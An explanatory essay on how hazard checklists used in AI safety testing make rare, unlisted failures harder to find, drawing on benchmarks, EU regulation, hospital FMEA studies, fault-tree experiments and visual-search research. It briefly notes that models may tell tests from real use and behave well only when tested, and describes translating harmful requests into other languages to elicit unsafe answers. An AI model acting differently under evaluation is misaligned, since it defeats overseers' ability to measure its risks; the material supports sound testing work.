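# How hazard checklists in AI safety testing affect the detection of rare failures nobody was told to look for

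## What a hazard checklist does in a safety test

Before a company releases an AI system, its own staff or outside evaluators usually test the system for harmful behaviour. Much of this testing starts from a hazard checklist, a list or taxonomy of harms or failures for testers to look for. An entry can be as broad as "privacy" or as narrow as instructions for making a particular poison. Some checklists are the basis for automated tests, in which one program sends thousands of prepared questions to a chatbot and another scores the answers. Others guide red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system fail or cause harm.

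Testers can't try every input to a system that accepts any text, so they have to decide where to look, and a list is the obvious way to decide. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) describe the main aim of AI red teaming as a view of a system's entire "harm surface" in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, and say that red teamers use taxonomies of risk to organise their attacks and sort their findings. But if a failure is rare and nobody has listed it, testers probably won't find it by accident. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) note in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that red teams often have no clear way to start searching for a failure that emerges only in rare situations.

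### From the list to the release decision

AILuminate, a benchmark (a standard test) from the nonprofit association MLCommons, includes every stage of a checklist-driven test. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) describe version 1.0 in *AILuminate*. A working group first wrote a standard with 12 hazard categories, including violent crimes, privacy, defamation, hate, and suicide and self-harm. For each category, the standard separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones. For instance, a chatbot may describe violent crime but may not enable, encourage or endorse it.

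Contracted suppliers then wrote prompts for each category. The official test set has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 per category, and MLCommons keeps it confidential so that developers can't tune their systems to it. Some prompts imitate a naive user who asks outright for something harmful, and others imitate a more knowledgeable user who adds a pretext, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. A panel of language models marks each answer as violating or nonviolating, and the system's score is the percentage of violating answers. That score determines a grade from Poor to Excellent. Excellent requires no more than 0.1% violating answers, while the other grades depend on the ratio of the system's score to that of a reference drawn from the best smaller, openly available models. Ghosh and colleagues want the overall grade to help non-specialists with yes-or-no questions such as "Should I release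 this system?"

European regulation takes a similar approach. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers makers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. A provider lists the large-scale risks its model could pose and adds those the code fixes in advance. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, gives these as cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The provider then evaluates the model for each risk and goes ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable.

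A hazard checklist is written before the test and determines which test inputs exist. *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark of recorded runs by AI agents (systems that act through software tools), builds its cases from a taxonomy of 8 risk sources, 14 failure modes and 10 kinds of harm, and is unusually explicit that this taxonomy is a scaffold for "coverage control". Checklists steer human testers in a similar way. At a red-teaming exercise during the 2024 CAMLIS security conference, described by Kennedy and colleagues, organisers told participants to make office software produce the harmful outputs described in six categories of a published risk typology.

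### The case for lists

A fixed set of prompts with a fixed scoring rule can be run again next month, or by somebody else. Ghosh and colleagues accept that human raters typically give the most accurate verdicts, but human rating of every answer is slow and hard to repeat, so they use models as judges and check them against a small number of human ratings. Repeatability also makes it possible to compare chatbots. If two chatbots face the same 12,000 prompts, the difference in their scores has little to do with how inventive each tester was that day. The comparison is still rough because the model judges make mistakes, and the resulting error band can span more than one grade.

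Lists also leave a record. A regulator can check whether a company tested its model for help with biological weapons, but can do little with an assurance that skilled testers looked carefully. The European Commission's code accordingly requires providers to report all relevant evaluation results, explain how they scored them, and include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. Lists guard against forgetting too, which is probably their oldest use.

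Kennedy and colleagues report two complaints critics have made about existing hazard lists: that in-house red teams favour the developer's own classes of harm over the ones users would name, and that popular typologies are too general to apply to a particular product. A better list would address both complaints, but would still leave open what happens to the failures it omits.

### Cued and uncued failures

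A cue is anything in the instructions that tells a tester to look for a given failure. Cues can be stronger or weaker. Kennedy and colleagues describe a 2024 pilot with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in which red teamers tried to make a meal-planning system give harmful advice about food. To illustrate, suppose (the details from here on are invented) that the system sometimes recommends peanut sauce to a user who has mentioned a peanut allergy.

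- The failure is specifically cued if the instructions name it: "check whether the system suggests allergens to users who have declared an allergy".
- It is cued by category if the instructions name only a broad class that contains it, such as "harmful food-related advice".
- A failure is uncued if nothing in the instructions points to it. If the meal planner also reveals another customer's home address while arranging a delivery, testers with a brief about food have no cue for that.

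A failure's level depends on both the failure and the instructions testers receive. If the same testers are given a list that includes "privacy", the leaked address becomes a failure cued by category. Many studies that vary how specific the instructions are never test the uncued level. For example, *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found that wording changes how often attacks succeed, but even its vaguest instructions named a domain such as physical harm.

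An "uncued" failure is one the testers' instructions didn't tell them to look for. The term is easily confused with "unprompted", which describes something a model does without being asked. If an agent told to tidy a folder emails a stranger about its contents, the behaviour is unprompted, but it is cued if the testers' list includes "contacts third parties without permission". Conversely, when a chatbot produces something harmful because a user plainly asked for it, the failure is prompted, but it is uncued if no entry on the list covers it.

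The word "coverage" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean list coverage, the share of listed hazards that testers tested, or failure coverage, the share of a system's actual failures that testing would reveal. AILuminate tests all 12 of its categories, so its list coverage is 100%, but its failure coverage is unknown because computing it would require a count of all the system's failures, including undiscovered ones. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) rates how well existing benchmarks address ten categories of risk, giving "High" to tool misuse and "Moderate" to direct misuse. Those ratings are useful for deciding which benchmark to build next, but they measure list coverage. A field could score "High" on all ten and still have poor failure coverage if the failures that matter fall outside those categories or the tests within each category are weak.

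### Where a failure gets lost

For a failure to change anything, several things have to go right in turn:

P(failure is caught) = P(a triggering input is tried) × P(the failure occurs on it) × P(the tester notices) × P(the decision responds)

Each probability is conditional on the steps before it. For example, the chance of noticing is the chance that a tester notices a failure that has occurred. For simplicity, the formula covers one failure and one triggering input at a time. The figures below are invented to show how the multiplication works.

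| Step | Specifically cued failure | Uncued failure |
|---|---|---|
| A triggering input is tried | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| The failure occurs on it | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The tester notices | 0.95 | 0.6 |
| The decision responds | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Failure is caught | 0.34 | 0.015 |

No step in the uncued column has a very low probability, except perhaps the top one, yet testers catch the cued failure about 23 times as often. Because the probabilities multiply, improving any one step has a limited effect. Perfect noticing would raise the chance of catching the uncued failure only from 0.015 to 0.025, while trying the triggering input as often as in the cued case would raise it to 0.12.

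A hazard checklist most directly affects which inputs testers try. If suppliers write 1,000 prompts for each of 12 categories, inputs for a thirteenth hazard turn up only by luck. But Ghosh and colleagues point out that a prompt written to elicit defamation can instead produce an answer that helps with a nonviolent crime. Both of those hazards are on the list, but a prompt could expose an unlisted failure in the same way.

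Even an attentive tester can fail to notice a failure that is on the screen. Under AILuminate's scoring rules, raters judge whether a medical, legal, financial or electoral answer contains advice and whether it carries a disclaimer, regardless of whether the advice appears to be true. A wrong drug dose followed by "consult a doctor" therefore counts as acceptable specialised advice, and the score does not record the failure even though the test prompted it. Ghosh and colleagues list inaccurate medical advice among the hazards that the benchmark leaves out, and the rule presumably spares raters from having to be physicians. This trade is reasonable, but it lowers the chance of noticing this kind of failure to nearly zero. Researchers who study human searchers usually report the complement of this probability, the miss rate, which is the share of failures or targets present that the searcher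 does not report.

The checklist also affects how people act on a result. Under the European code, providers define acceptance criteria for each risk they have identified, typically as tiers of capability. A surprising result that belongs to no identified risk has no tier, so whoever raises it must first argue that it matters. The code partly offsets this by requiring providers to judge the overall risk as well, and to update the list after incidents and near misses. They must also include open-ended testing (testing with a broad aim and no fixed list of failures to check) "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours". But this requirement comes under the analysis of each identified risk, and its stated purpose is to improve understanding of that risk, so read literally, it covers exploration that still starts from a listed risk.

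The remaining step, whether the failure occurs once a tester has tried a triggering input, depends on the model rather than the checklist. The elicitation probability is the chance that a given query produces a given behaviour in any one sample from the model, and for a rare failure it is often low. If the 0.5 in the table is changed to 0.01, the results fall to about 0.007 for the cued failure and 0.0003 for the uncued one. The ratio between them stays the same, but a single attempt will now almost certainly miss even the cued failure, so testers have to run the same input many times. (A failure can also be rare because very few inputs trigger it, in which case testers are likely to miss it a step earlier, by never trying one of those inputs.) The elicitation probability can also be lower in testing than after release. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026)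 says it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and a model that does so might behave well in a test on an input that would trigger the failure after release.

### Failing to help, or making things worse

The gap between 0.34 and 0.015 is between a failure on the checklist and one left off it. People naturally find more of what they are told to look for, so the gap does not show that checklists do any harm. It is still unclear whether a checklist that omits a failure makes testers worse at finding it than they would be with no checklist, or just doesn't help them find it.

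To test whether a checklist makes people less likely to catch a failure it omits, an experimenter needs two groups with the same time and the same system, one using the list and one working without a list. Suppose the group with the list catches the failure with probability 0.015. If the other group has the same chance, the list does no harm, and testers can fix a missing entry by adding it. But suppose people without a list try more varied inputs (0.15 instead of 0.1) and read the outputs with a more open mind (0.7 instead of 0.6). Their chance of catching the failure is then 0.026, and the list has reduced the other group's chance by over two fifths. Adding entries would help only with the failures someone thinks to add, and the list would still make testers more likely to miss the rest. The list might also improve detection by sending testers to parts of the system they would not otherwise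 have tried.

Checklists can still be worth using overall even if they make testers miss more unlisted failures. In the invented example, if testers without a list would catch any given failure with probability 0.026, a list raises that probability by about 0.316 for each listed failure and lowers it by about 0.011 for each unlisted one. The list does more harm than good only if the system has more than about 28 unlisted failures for every listed one, or if the unlisted failures are much more serious. The second condition is troubling because testers can't judge the severity of failures that haven't been found.

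## How failures are left off a list, and why the omission goes unnoticed

No full record of a system's failures exists when testing starts, so people write hazard checklists from past incidents, harms named in earlier lists, and their own training and experience. These sources are sensible, but each leaves out some kinds of failure more than others, and people who read the finished list tend to underestimate what is missing.

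### Where the entries come from

Hospitals make such lists using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a well-documented method from the aerospace and car industries. Staff from several professions draw a flowchart of a process, such as giving a drug, and write down how each step could fail. They score each failure for severity, probability and detectability, then multiply the scores to decide what to fix first.

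Failures can be left out before anyone draws the flowchart. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* describes a six-month trial in paediatric and adolescent care in which staff proposed 19 topics and completed 8 assessments. Seven of the others were not done for lack of time, and in three cases the person responsible thought an assessment unnecessary. Of the eight completed, four dealt with new processes, three with recent changes and one with reported adverse events. An old process with no reported problems therefore had little chance of getting a hazard list.

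Past incidents are a skewed sample too. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a comparison of causes of death with a year's coverage in two American newspapers. Diseases killed about 16 times as many people as accidents, but the newspapers ran over three times as many articles about accidents. People's estimates of how often each cause kills followed the coverage closely, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.85 for the two newspapers after allowing for the true frequencies. *Facts vs. Fears* notes that influence could run in either direction, since editors also print what readers already worry about. Someone listing hazards from memory would presumably remember the dramatic ones.

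Databases of AI incidents can also miss failures, because their entries come mostly from English-language news (Gaikwad, 2026, *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*). If a chatbot harms people whose problems that news rarely covers, the harm is unlikely to reach a database or a checklist built from one.

Authors also borrow from each other. The harm taxonomy in *X-AgentRed* (2026), a system for testing AI agents, merges four sources: three research projects and a catalogue of threats from OWASP, a software security organisation. A merged list still has any gap that all its sources share, and authors from one tradition probably share quite a few. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) traces one such gap to red teaming's origins in adversarial exercises, which lead testers to picture an attacker. That framing often sidelines harms such as the marginalising of dialects,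 where there may be no attacker to imitate. Lists can also miss harms from new capabilities. Microsoft's red team writes in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) that benchmarks measure "preexisting notions of harm", and the team has to explore unfamiliar behaviour before it can define new categories.

### Two teams, one process, different lists

In 2009 two teams at separate teaching hospitals in the same English NHS trust each ran FMEA on prescribing, giving and monitoring the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The teams divided the process into similar steps, and each listed 50 possible failures. Only 17 failures appeared on both lists. Each team had therefore left out 33 failures that the other had recorded.

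The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many failures both teams missed. Suppose the teams drew independently from one pool of failures, all equally easy to think of. Each team found 17 of the other's 50, or 34%, so 50 failures would be about 34% of the pool, which makes the pool about 147. The two lists together name 83, leaving about 64 on neither. But colleagues in one trust share training and habits, so they probably overlook many of the same failures, which would make the true number higher. Two teams can also describe the same failure differently, which would make the overlap look too small and the estimate too large.

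There is also direct evidence that teams share omissions. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compared two teams' lists with incidents that staff had reported to the trust between January 2006 and January 2009. Of 22 comparable incidents, 13 were of types that the teams had identified. The nine that neither team had listed were seven omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure in the comparison, and two drugs prescribed by the wrong route. The trust presumably had most of these reports on file before the teams met.

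A researcher who spent two weeks shadowing pharmacists on the wards mapped the same main steps as the teams, so the teams hadn't misunderstood the work. The flowchart may have been part of the problem. It shows what staff do, so a team asks how each action could go wrong and may not think of a dose that nobody gives. Engineering has a comparable gap in failures that cross from one component to another. Slovic and colleagues recount that a single fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama damaged all five emergency core cooling systems because their electrical cables ran too close together. A list that takes the cooling systems one by one has no obvious place for such a fire.

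Twenty-two incidents are a small sample, and staff do not report everything that goes wrong, so the comparison can show that a list is incomplete but not how incomplete. Shebl and colleagues also invited 56 health workers from outside the teams to comment, and only three did. One of them named several missing failures straight away, including failures to check for allergies and to record the patient's weight and age.

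These hospital teams had an easier job than people writing a checklist for a new AI model. Staff had given these antibiotics many times, and the trust kept records of what went wrong. A model that nobody outside the company has used has no such history, so people who leave a failure off its checklist may have nothing to check the list against until after release.

### When the defenders know the list

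A company's own engineers can usually read the hazard checklist before the test. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work, and several described work that a list defined in advance. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and internet monitoring firms. The testers then wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would reproduce them. At a social media company, a team of four divided up a keyword list and discussed only the assigned words. For that team, a harmful comment that contains no listed keyword is an uncued failure, meaning one that nobody told them to look for.

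Ren and colleagues argue that defence teams who know a taxonomy in advance often strengthen the system against the listed patterns before red teamers arrive. Attacks in known categories then achieve less, and managers push red teamers to try something new. The evidence for this is thin, since it is the researchers' interpretation of their interviews, illustrated by one participant. This was the expert with the keyword list, whose manager told red teamers to use their imaginations because engineers would already have fixed any strategy documented online. That instruction could even send testers towards unlisted failures. Another participant described the reverse problem, in which red teamers who know how colleagues trained a model look where they expect bugs based on that training, and become less creative.

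Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it would affect how to read a test score. Engineers use a list to strengthen a system against the hazards on it, which benefits users, but the better they do, the less anyone can infer from the score about other hazards. Suppose a chatbot has ten listed hazards and ten unlisted ones, all equally relevant in use, and each produces a failure on 5% of relevant inputs. If engineers who study the list cut the rate for the listed ten to 0.1%, the test score improves fiftyfold, but the average failure rate across all twenty falls only to 2.55%.

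Ren and colleagues still recommend that red teamers use taxonomies to compare and combine strategies and to find blind spots in a system's defences. That is reasonable if testers use the list as a record of where others have already looked.

### Searching harder inside a fixed list

Several recent studies report that automated red teaming finds more vulnerabilities than human red teamers do, at lower cost. Gaikwad argues that this does not make the humans dispensable, as some readers conclude, because the comparisons take place inside a threat model, the set of harms, attacks and settings that a benchmark's designers chose to cover. A program can search that set more thoroughly than people can, but it cannot discover that the set lacks an entry. Gaikwad uses the term "threat-model coverage gap" for the difference between the population the designers had in mind and the population that uses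 the system.

His main precedent is cryptography. For about two decades, academic cryptographers judged systems by the strength of their mathematics. In 1993 Ross Anderson surveyed fraud against cash machines and found that almost none of it involved breaking the mathematics. Thieves exploited faulty implementations, deployment mistakes and weak human procedures. Researchers with other backgrounds found later attacks, such as recovering a secret key from the time a computer takes to finish a calculation.

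Pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood, are a second example, from medicine. Manufacturers calibrated them mostly on light-skinned people. A 2020 study found that the devices read dangerously low oxygen as normal nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. This case fits the argument less well, because researchers had documented the effect years earlier and nobody fixed it, so part of the problem was a weak response to a known failure.

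In AI testing, the argument is strongest where a program takes both its targets and its scoring rule from the list. If the program happens to trigger an unlisted harm, the judge has no category for it, so the result isn't recorded as a failure. The chance of anyone noticing the harm is then close to zero. A search of this kind could still expose a missing entry, because a judge with a broader idea of harm might notice it, as might a person who reads the outputs.

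Gaikwad tested whether the gap persists by giving 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a published collection, to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small, openly available model from Meta. He used the English originals and machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. A second small model labelled each response safe or unsafe. He set aside 25 requests about copyright because they measured ability rather than safety, as the model could reproduce English song lyrics but couldn't write fluent Yoruba ones. The English versions of the remaining 75 requests drew no unsafe responses. The translations drew 35 unsafe responses out of 375, or 9.3%, with 5 to 8 in each language.

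The 375 translations are five versions of the same 75 prompts. The reported significance test (p = 0.0013) treats all the responses as separate observations, which makes the evidence look broader than it is. As few as ten prompts could account for all 35 unsafe responses. A fairer check takes one language at a time and compares each prompt with its own translation. In Tagalog, where the evidence is weakest, five prompts changed from safe to unsafe and none changed the other way. If changes in both directions were equally likely, this would happen about 3% of the time. For Swahili and Bengali, with eight changes each, the figure is 0.4%. Reusing the same prompts therefore doesn't explain the result.

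Labelling errors might explain the difference between English and the other languages. If the second model wrongly flagged about 9% of harmless answers in the other languages and none in English, those errors would produce the whole difference. Gaikwad acknowledges that he did not check for this, and that no Yoruba speaker had verified the six responses behind one of his highest rates. The probe also covers only one model, which is much smaller than the leading commercial systems.

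A larger problem is that every harm in the probe was already on the list, and only the language changed. If the labels are right, the result shows that testers who work through a harm list in English can miss the same harms in Swahili. It doesn't show that a search missed an unlisted kind of harm. The method was also automated, with one program translating an English list and another scoring the answers. Someone first had to think of varying the language, so testers from other backgrounds may still be useful, but the probe doesn't test whether they are. Gaikwad describes a better test, which would compare an automated attacker confined to an English-centred list with evaluators native to other settings, and count the locally specific harms each finds.

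He also cites an automated method that found up to 195% more safety failures in other languages than in English. That comparison is between conversations of several turns and single English questions, so conversation length could explain part of the gap.

One of his recommendations, which would take very little effort, is that a benchmark's authors state which languages, jurisdictions and settings they left out. But stating an exclusion helps only if readers allow for it, and experimental evidence suggests that people allow too little for what a list leaves out.

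### The car that won't start

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches, and engineers use them to estimate the risks of complex systems. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested how people respond when branches are missing. The full version of their tree for a car that fails to start had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a catch-all, "All Other Problems".

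Slovic and colleagues recount that 93 college students saw the full tree, 29 saw a pruned tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. The experimenters asked everyone to imagine 100 trips delayed by a car that wouldn't start and to estimate how many delays each category caused. They explained in the instructions that the chart had a catch-all because the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility.

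Cars still fail for the same reasons when a branch is removed from the diagram. A student who can't see "ignition" should therefore put ignition failures under "All Other Problems", and that category's share should equal its share on the full tree plus the shares of the removed branches. For the first pruned tree, that is 0.078 + 0.195 + 0.144 + 0.051 = 0.468, but the students gave it 0.140.

| Who saw the pruned tree | Branches removed | Catch-all on the full tree | Catch-all if removed causes did not exist | Catch-all on the pruned tree | Share consistency required |
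|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 0.078 | 0.128 | 0.140 | 0.468 |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 0.078 | 0.167 | 0.227 | 0.611 |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 0.060 | 0.097 | 0.215 | 0.441 |

The fourth column is an extra calculation from the published averages. It shows what the catch-all would receive if the removed causes never occurred and everything else kept its relative size. The first group of students, whose list left out the starter, gave the catch-all very close to this amount. The students whose list left out battery, fuel and engine gave it a little more than the calculated amount.

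The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the deletions as lay people. That seems slightly harsh, because the mechanics gave the catch-all 49% of the share that consistency required, against 30% for students who saw the same pruned tree. Only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the pruned one, so the difference may not be reliable. But *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, although they too failed to adjust completely.

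These experiments measured how likely people judged failures to be, not whether they could find them. A mechanic who gives "All Other Problems" too small a share might still find a broken starter within minutes, so the results can't show that an incomplete checklist makes testers find less. They are more relevant to somebody who reads a list of hazards or a set of test results and has to judge how much risk lies outside it. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also judged starting failures from all causes to be less likely than people who saw the full tree did. A manager deciding whether to release a chatbot makes a similar judgement, often without even a catch-all category as a reminder of other risks. AILuminate's overall grade, for example, comes from answers to prompts in its 12 categories, which in effect gives every other hazard a weight of zero.

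Fischhoff and colleagues also changed the tree without removing anything. Adding detail had only small effects, but when they split one branch into two, people judged that part of the problem to be more important. So a list's headings can change how large a risk looks even when the list is complete. If a developer split "privacy" into five categories and left "fraud" as one, readers might well see privacy as the larger share of the danger, whatever the failure rates.

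### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general account of such judgements in 1994, which they called support theory. In ordinary probability theory, two descriptions of the same event must have the same probability. In support theory people judge descriptions, and two descriptions of one event can receive different probabilities. Each description A has some support, s(A), which is the strength of the evidence for it that a person has in mind. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is then:

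P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

The theory's central assumption is that naming the parts of a possibility tends to raise its support. If A is a broad description and A1 and A2 name separate parts that together make it up, then s(A) ≤ s(A1) + s(A2). Naming a part can remind people of a possibility they had forgotten, or make one they already had in mind seem more substantial.

The fault-tree results fit this well, and the formula can measure the loss. If the students' shares on the full tree measure support, then battery, fuel and engine have a combined support of 0.533. On the pruned tree that kept those three branches, students gave the catch-all 0.140, so its support x must satisfy x / (x + 0.533) = 0.140, which makes x about 0.087. The same causes had a support of 0.468 when they were named separately, so they kept about 19% of it without their names.

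The same calculation gives 19% for the other group of students and 35% for the mechanics. The student groups may match by chance, since these are averages from small samples. Support theory predicts the direction of the loss but not its size.

Doctors show the same tendency with diagnoses. In a 1995 study by Donald Redelmeier, Koehler, Varda Liberman and Tversky, physicians read a short case history of a young woman with abdominal pain. Some divided the probability among two named diagnoses and "none of the above". Others had the same two diagnoses, three more named ones and "none of the above". In the group with two named diagnoses, "none of the above" received 50% on average. In the group with five, the same possibilities received 69% in total, because three of them now had names. By the same formula, the unnamed diagnoses kept about 45% of their support. The loss was smaller than among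 the students, but it occurred among physicians judging a medical case.

### Why the missing share goes elsewhere

Support theory describes the pattern but allows for more than one cause. The original authors favoured availability, the tendency to judge something likely when examples come to mind easily. On this view, which Slovic and colleagues sum up as "out of sight, out of mind", a student who doesn't see "ignition" on the chart thinks of few ignition faults, so the catch-all seems nearly empty.

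Edward Hirt and John Castellan offered a different explanation in 1988. They argued that people who see a pruned tree interpret the remaining branches more broadly to cover the missing causes. A driver who thinks of a corroded cable but finds no branch for the starting system may count it under "battery". The low share for the catch-all would then be partly due to how people classify the causes they think of, rather than to forgetting them.

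Readers may also trust whoever drew the chart. The instructions described the three remaining branches as "major deficiencies" that stop a car from starting, so the students could reasonably have inferred that anything missing was minor. People may also start by giving each branch an equal share and then adjust too little, which would explain why a branch seems more important after someone splits it in two.

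These explanations call for different remedies in AI testing. If testers misfile failures, clearer definitions would help. If readers trust the list too much, its authors could explain how they made it and what they didn't consider. Neither remedy would do much for a hazard that nobody thinks of.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tried to separate availability, ambiguity and credibility. They varied how believable the cover story was, and separately observed which causes people could generate and how people sorted causes into categories. They concluded that biased availability is a broad threat to likelihood estimates and that ambiguity can add to it. Generating causes is closer to discovering failures than estimating likelihoods is, since a tester who can't think of a failure can't deliberately write a prompt to provoke it. But a tester can also come across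 a failure they hadn't thought of, and may or may not notice it.

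## How searchers miss rare targets that are loosely named or not named

A tester can overlook an unlisted failure in a transcript they have read, for at least three reasons. The failure may be so rare that the tester has stopped expecting one, the instructions may name only a broad category that includes it, or they may not mention it at all. These problems can occur together, but they need different remedies, since adding a failure to a checklist names it but doesn't make it more common. Most of the evidence comes from people searching pictures and medical scans.

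### Rare targets

In screening programmes, people look for things that are almost never there. About three or four of every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America have it, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, whereas half the pictures in a typical laboratory search task contain a target. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) tested whether prevalence (the share of cases in which the target is present) affects how often people miss the target. Volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures somewhat like X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, researchers have since found it when people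 look for driving hazards or read mammograms.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner suggested that people learn when to give up. A searcher who has found nothing must at some point decide that nothing is there, and that point is called the quitting threshold. Searchers stop a little sooner after each correct "no" and search longer after a miss, if they find out about it. If half the pictures contain a tool, misses happen often enough to keep people careful. If only one in a hundred does, a searcher gives about a hundred correct "no" answers between tools, and may by then be stopping sooner than it normally takes to find one.

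Outside the laboratory, people seldom learn what they missed, so something else must determine when they stop searching. Becker, Rodriguez and Pontious (2022), in *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, suspected that people go by how long it takes them to find targets. They tracked volunteers' eyes and inserted a target near where each person was looking at a chosen moment, which let them vary the finding time without otherwise changing the pictures. The average finding time affected how long people searched pictures with no target before giving up. If finding targets quickly makes people quit sooner, as seems likely, a tester who keeps finding obvious failures might stop reading other transcripts too soon.

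The prevalence effect persists when people search for common and rare targets together, so boredom from a long run of empty pictures is probably not the whole explanation. In one such experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, searchers missed 11% of common targets, 25% of rarer ones and 52% of very rare ones. Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players inspect simulated luggage, produced a similar pattern even though half the searches had something to find. Players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 that appeared less than 0.15% of the time (Medical Xpress, 2013). The rare items may also have been harder to recognise. Still, these results suggest that a tester who regularly finds harmful outputs can be poor at noticing a rare kind.

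### Did they see it after all?

*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) offered a less worrying explanation, that perhaps people often saw the rare tool but had already pressed "no" out of habit. Twenty volunteers looked for tools among toys, food, clothing and birds, and half of the volunteers could press a key to reverse their previous answer. Those without that option missed 10% of tools when half the pictures contained one and 31% when 2% did. Those with it missed 4% and 10%, and without their corrections they would have missed 27% of the rare tools. Even people who couldn't correct themselves slowed down after missing a rare tool, although nobody had told them about the mistake.

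A study of ten people is weak evidence for Fleck and Mitroff's conclusion that prevalence doesn't affect errors when people can correct them. The participants' miss rate still more than doubled, and so small a group could easily fail to show a real difference. In three later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, letting people correct their answers did not eliminate the prevalence effect. Habitual key presses also can't easily explain results from mixed searches. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* points out that people searching for common and rare targets at once still miss the rarer one more often, even though boredom, motor errors and early quitting should affect both alike.

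Signal detection theory, a standard account of yes-or-no decisions, helps to show what changes. It separates how well a person can tell targets from other things (sensitivity, d′) from how much evidence they want before saying "yes" (the criterion, c):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, a hit is a target the searcher reports, and a false alarm is a "yes" when there is no target. The last two columns below are calculated from the average rates for Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers who could not correct their answers.

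| Pictures with a tool | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 81% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 2% | 69% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 |

Sensitivity stays the same while the criterion becomes stricter. So the volunteers didn't get worse at telling tools from other objects, but they became less willing to say "yes". (A habit of pressing "no" would look much the same in these figures.)

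When 20 of 1,000 pictures contain a tool, the strictest criterion in the table produces about 6 misses and 1 false alarm. The most relaxed one would produce more mistakes in total, with 2 misses and 7 false alarms. The relaxed criterion is better only if a miss is more than about one and a half times as bad as a false alarm. That is usually true in safety testing, but a tester who wants to be right as often as possible will drift towards the strict criterion.

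*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found the same pattern. People adopted a much stricter criterion when targets were rare, by 1.8 standard deviations on average, with no reliable change in sensitivity. Professionals shifted no less than novices. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can be a sign that journals favored striking results. The shift was also larger when people were told after every picture whether they were right. AI testers rarely get such feedback, so laboratory studies that provide it may overstate how much rarity affects testers. However, Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback, and misses still tripled.

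### Targets named only by category

Incidental findings in radiology, which are abnormalities other than the one the doctor set out to find, resemble failures that a tester has been told about only by category. A doctor checking a chest X-ray for pneumonia knows to report a tumour too, but may miss it. In *How did I miss that?*, Wolfe, Alaoui Soce and Schill (2017) designed a laboratory version of this task called mixed hybrid search, in which people search a screen for any of several targets held in memory.

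Twelve volunteers in each experiment memorised three specific pictures, such as one rabbit, one truck and one spoon, and three categories, such as masks, furniture and plants. In the first experiment they had to score perfectly on a memory test before starting, so they knew what to look for. They then searched displays of 4 to 16 objects and missed 9% of the memorised pictures but 27% of the category members.

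The second experiment varied how often each type of target appeared. Each row below compares the results for the two types at the same prevalence.

| Displays containing this type of target | Memorised pictures missed | Category members missed |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5% | 14% |
| 25% | 9% | 23% |
| 10% | 17% | 37.5% |

At the same prevalence, people missed category members between two and three times as often as memorised pictures. Cutting prevalence from 40% to 10% roughly tripled the miss rate. The two effects compound, so people missed rare category members more than seven times as often as common memorised pictures. This comparison is rough because the top and bottom rows each combine figures from two conditions.

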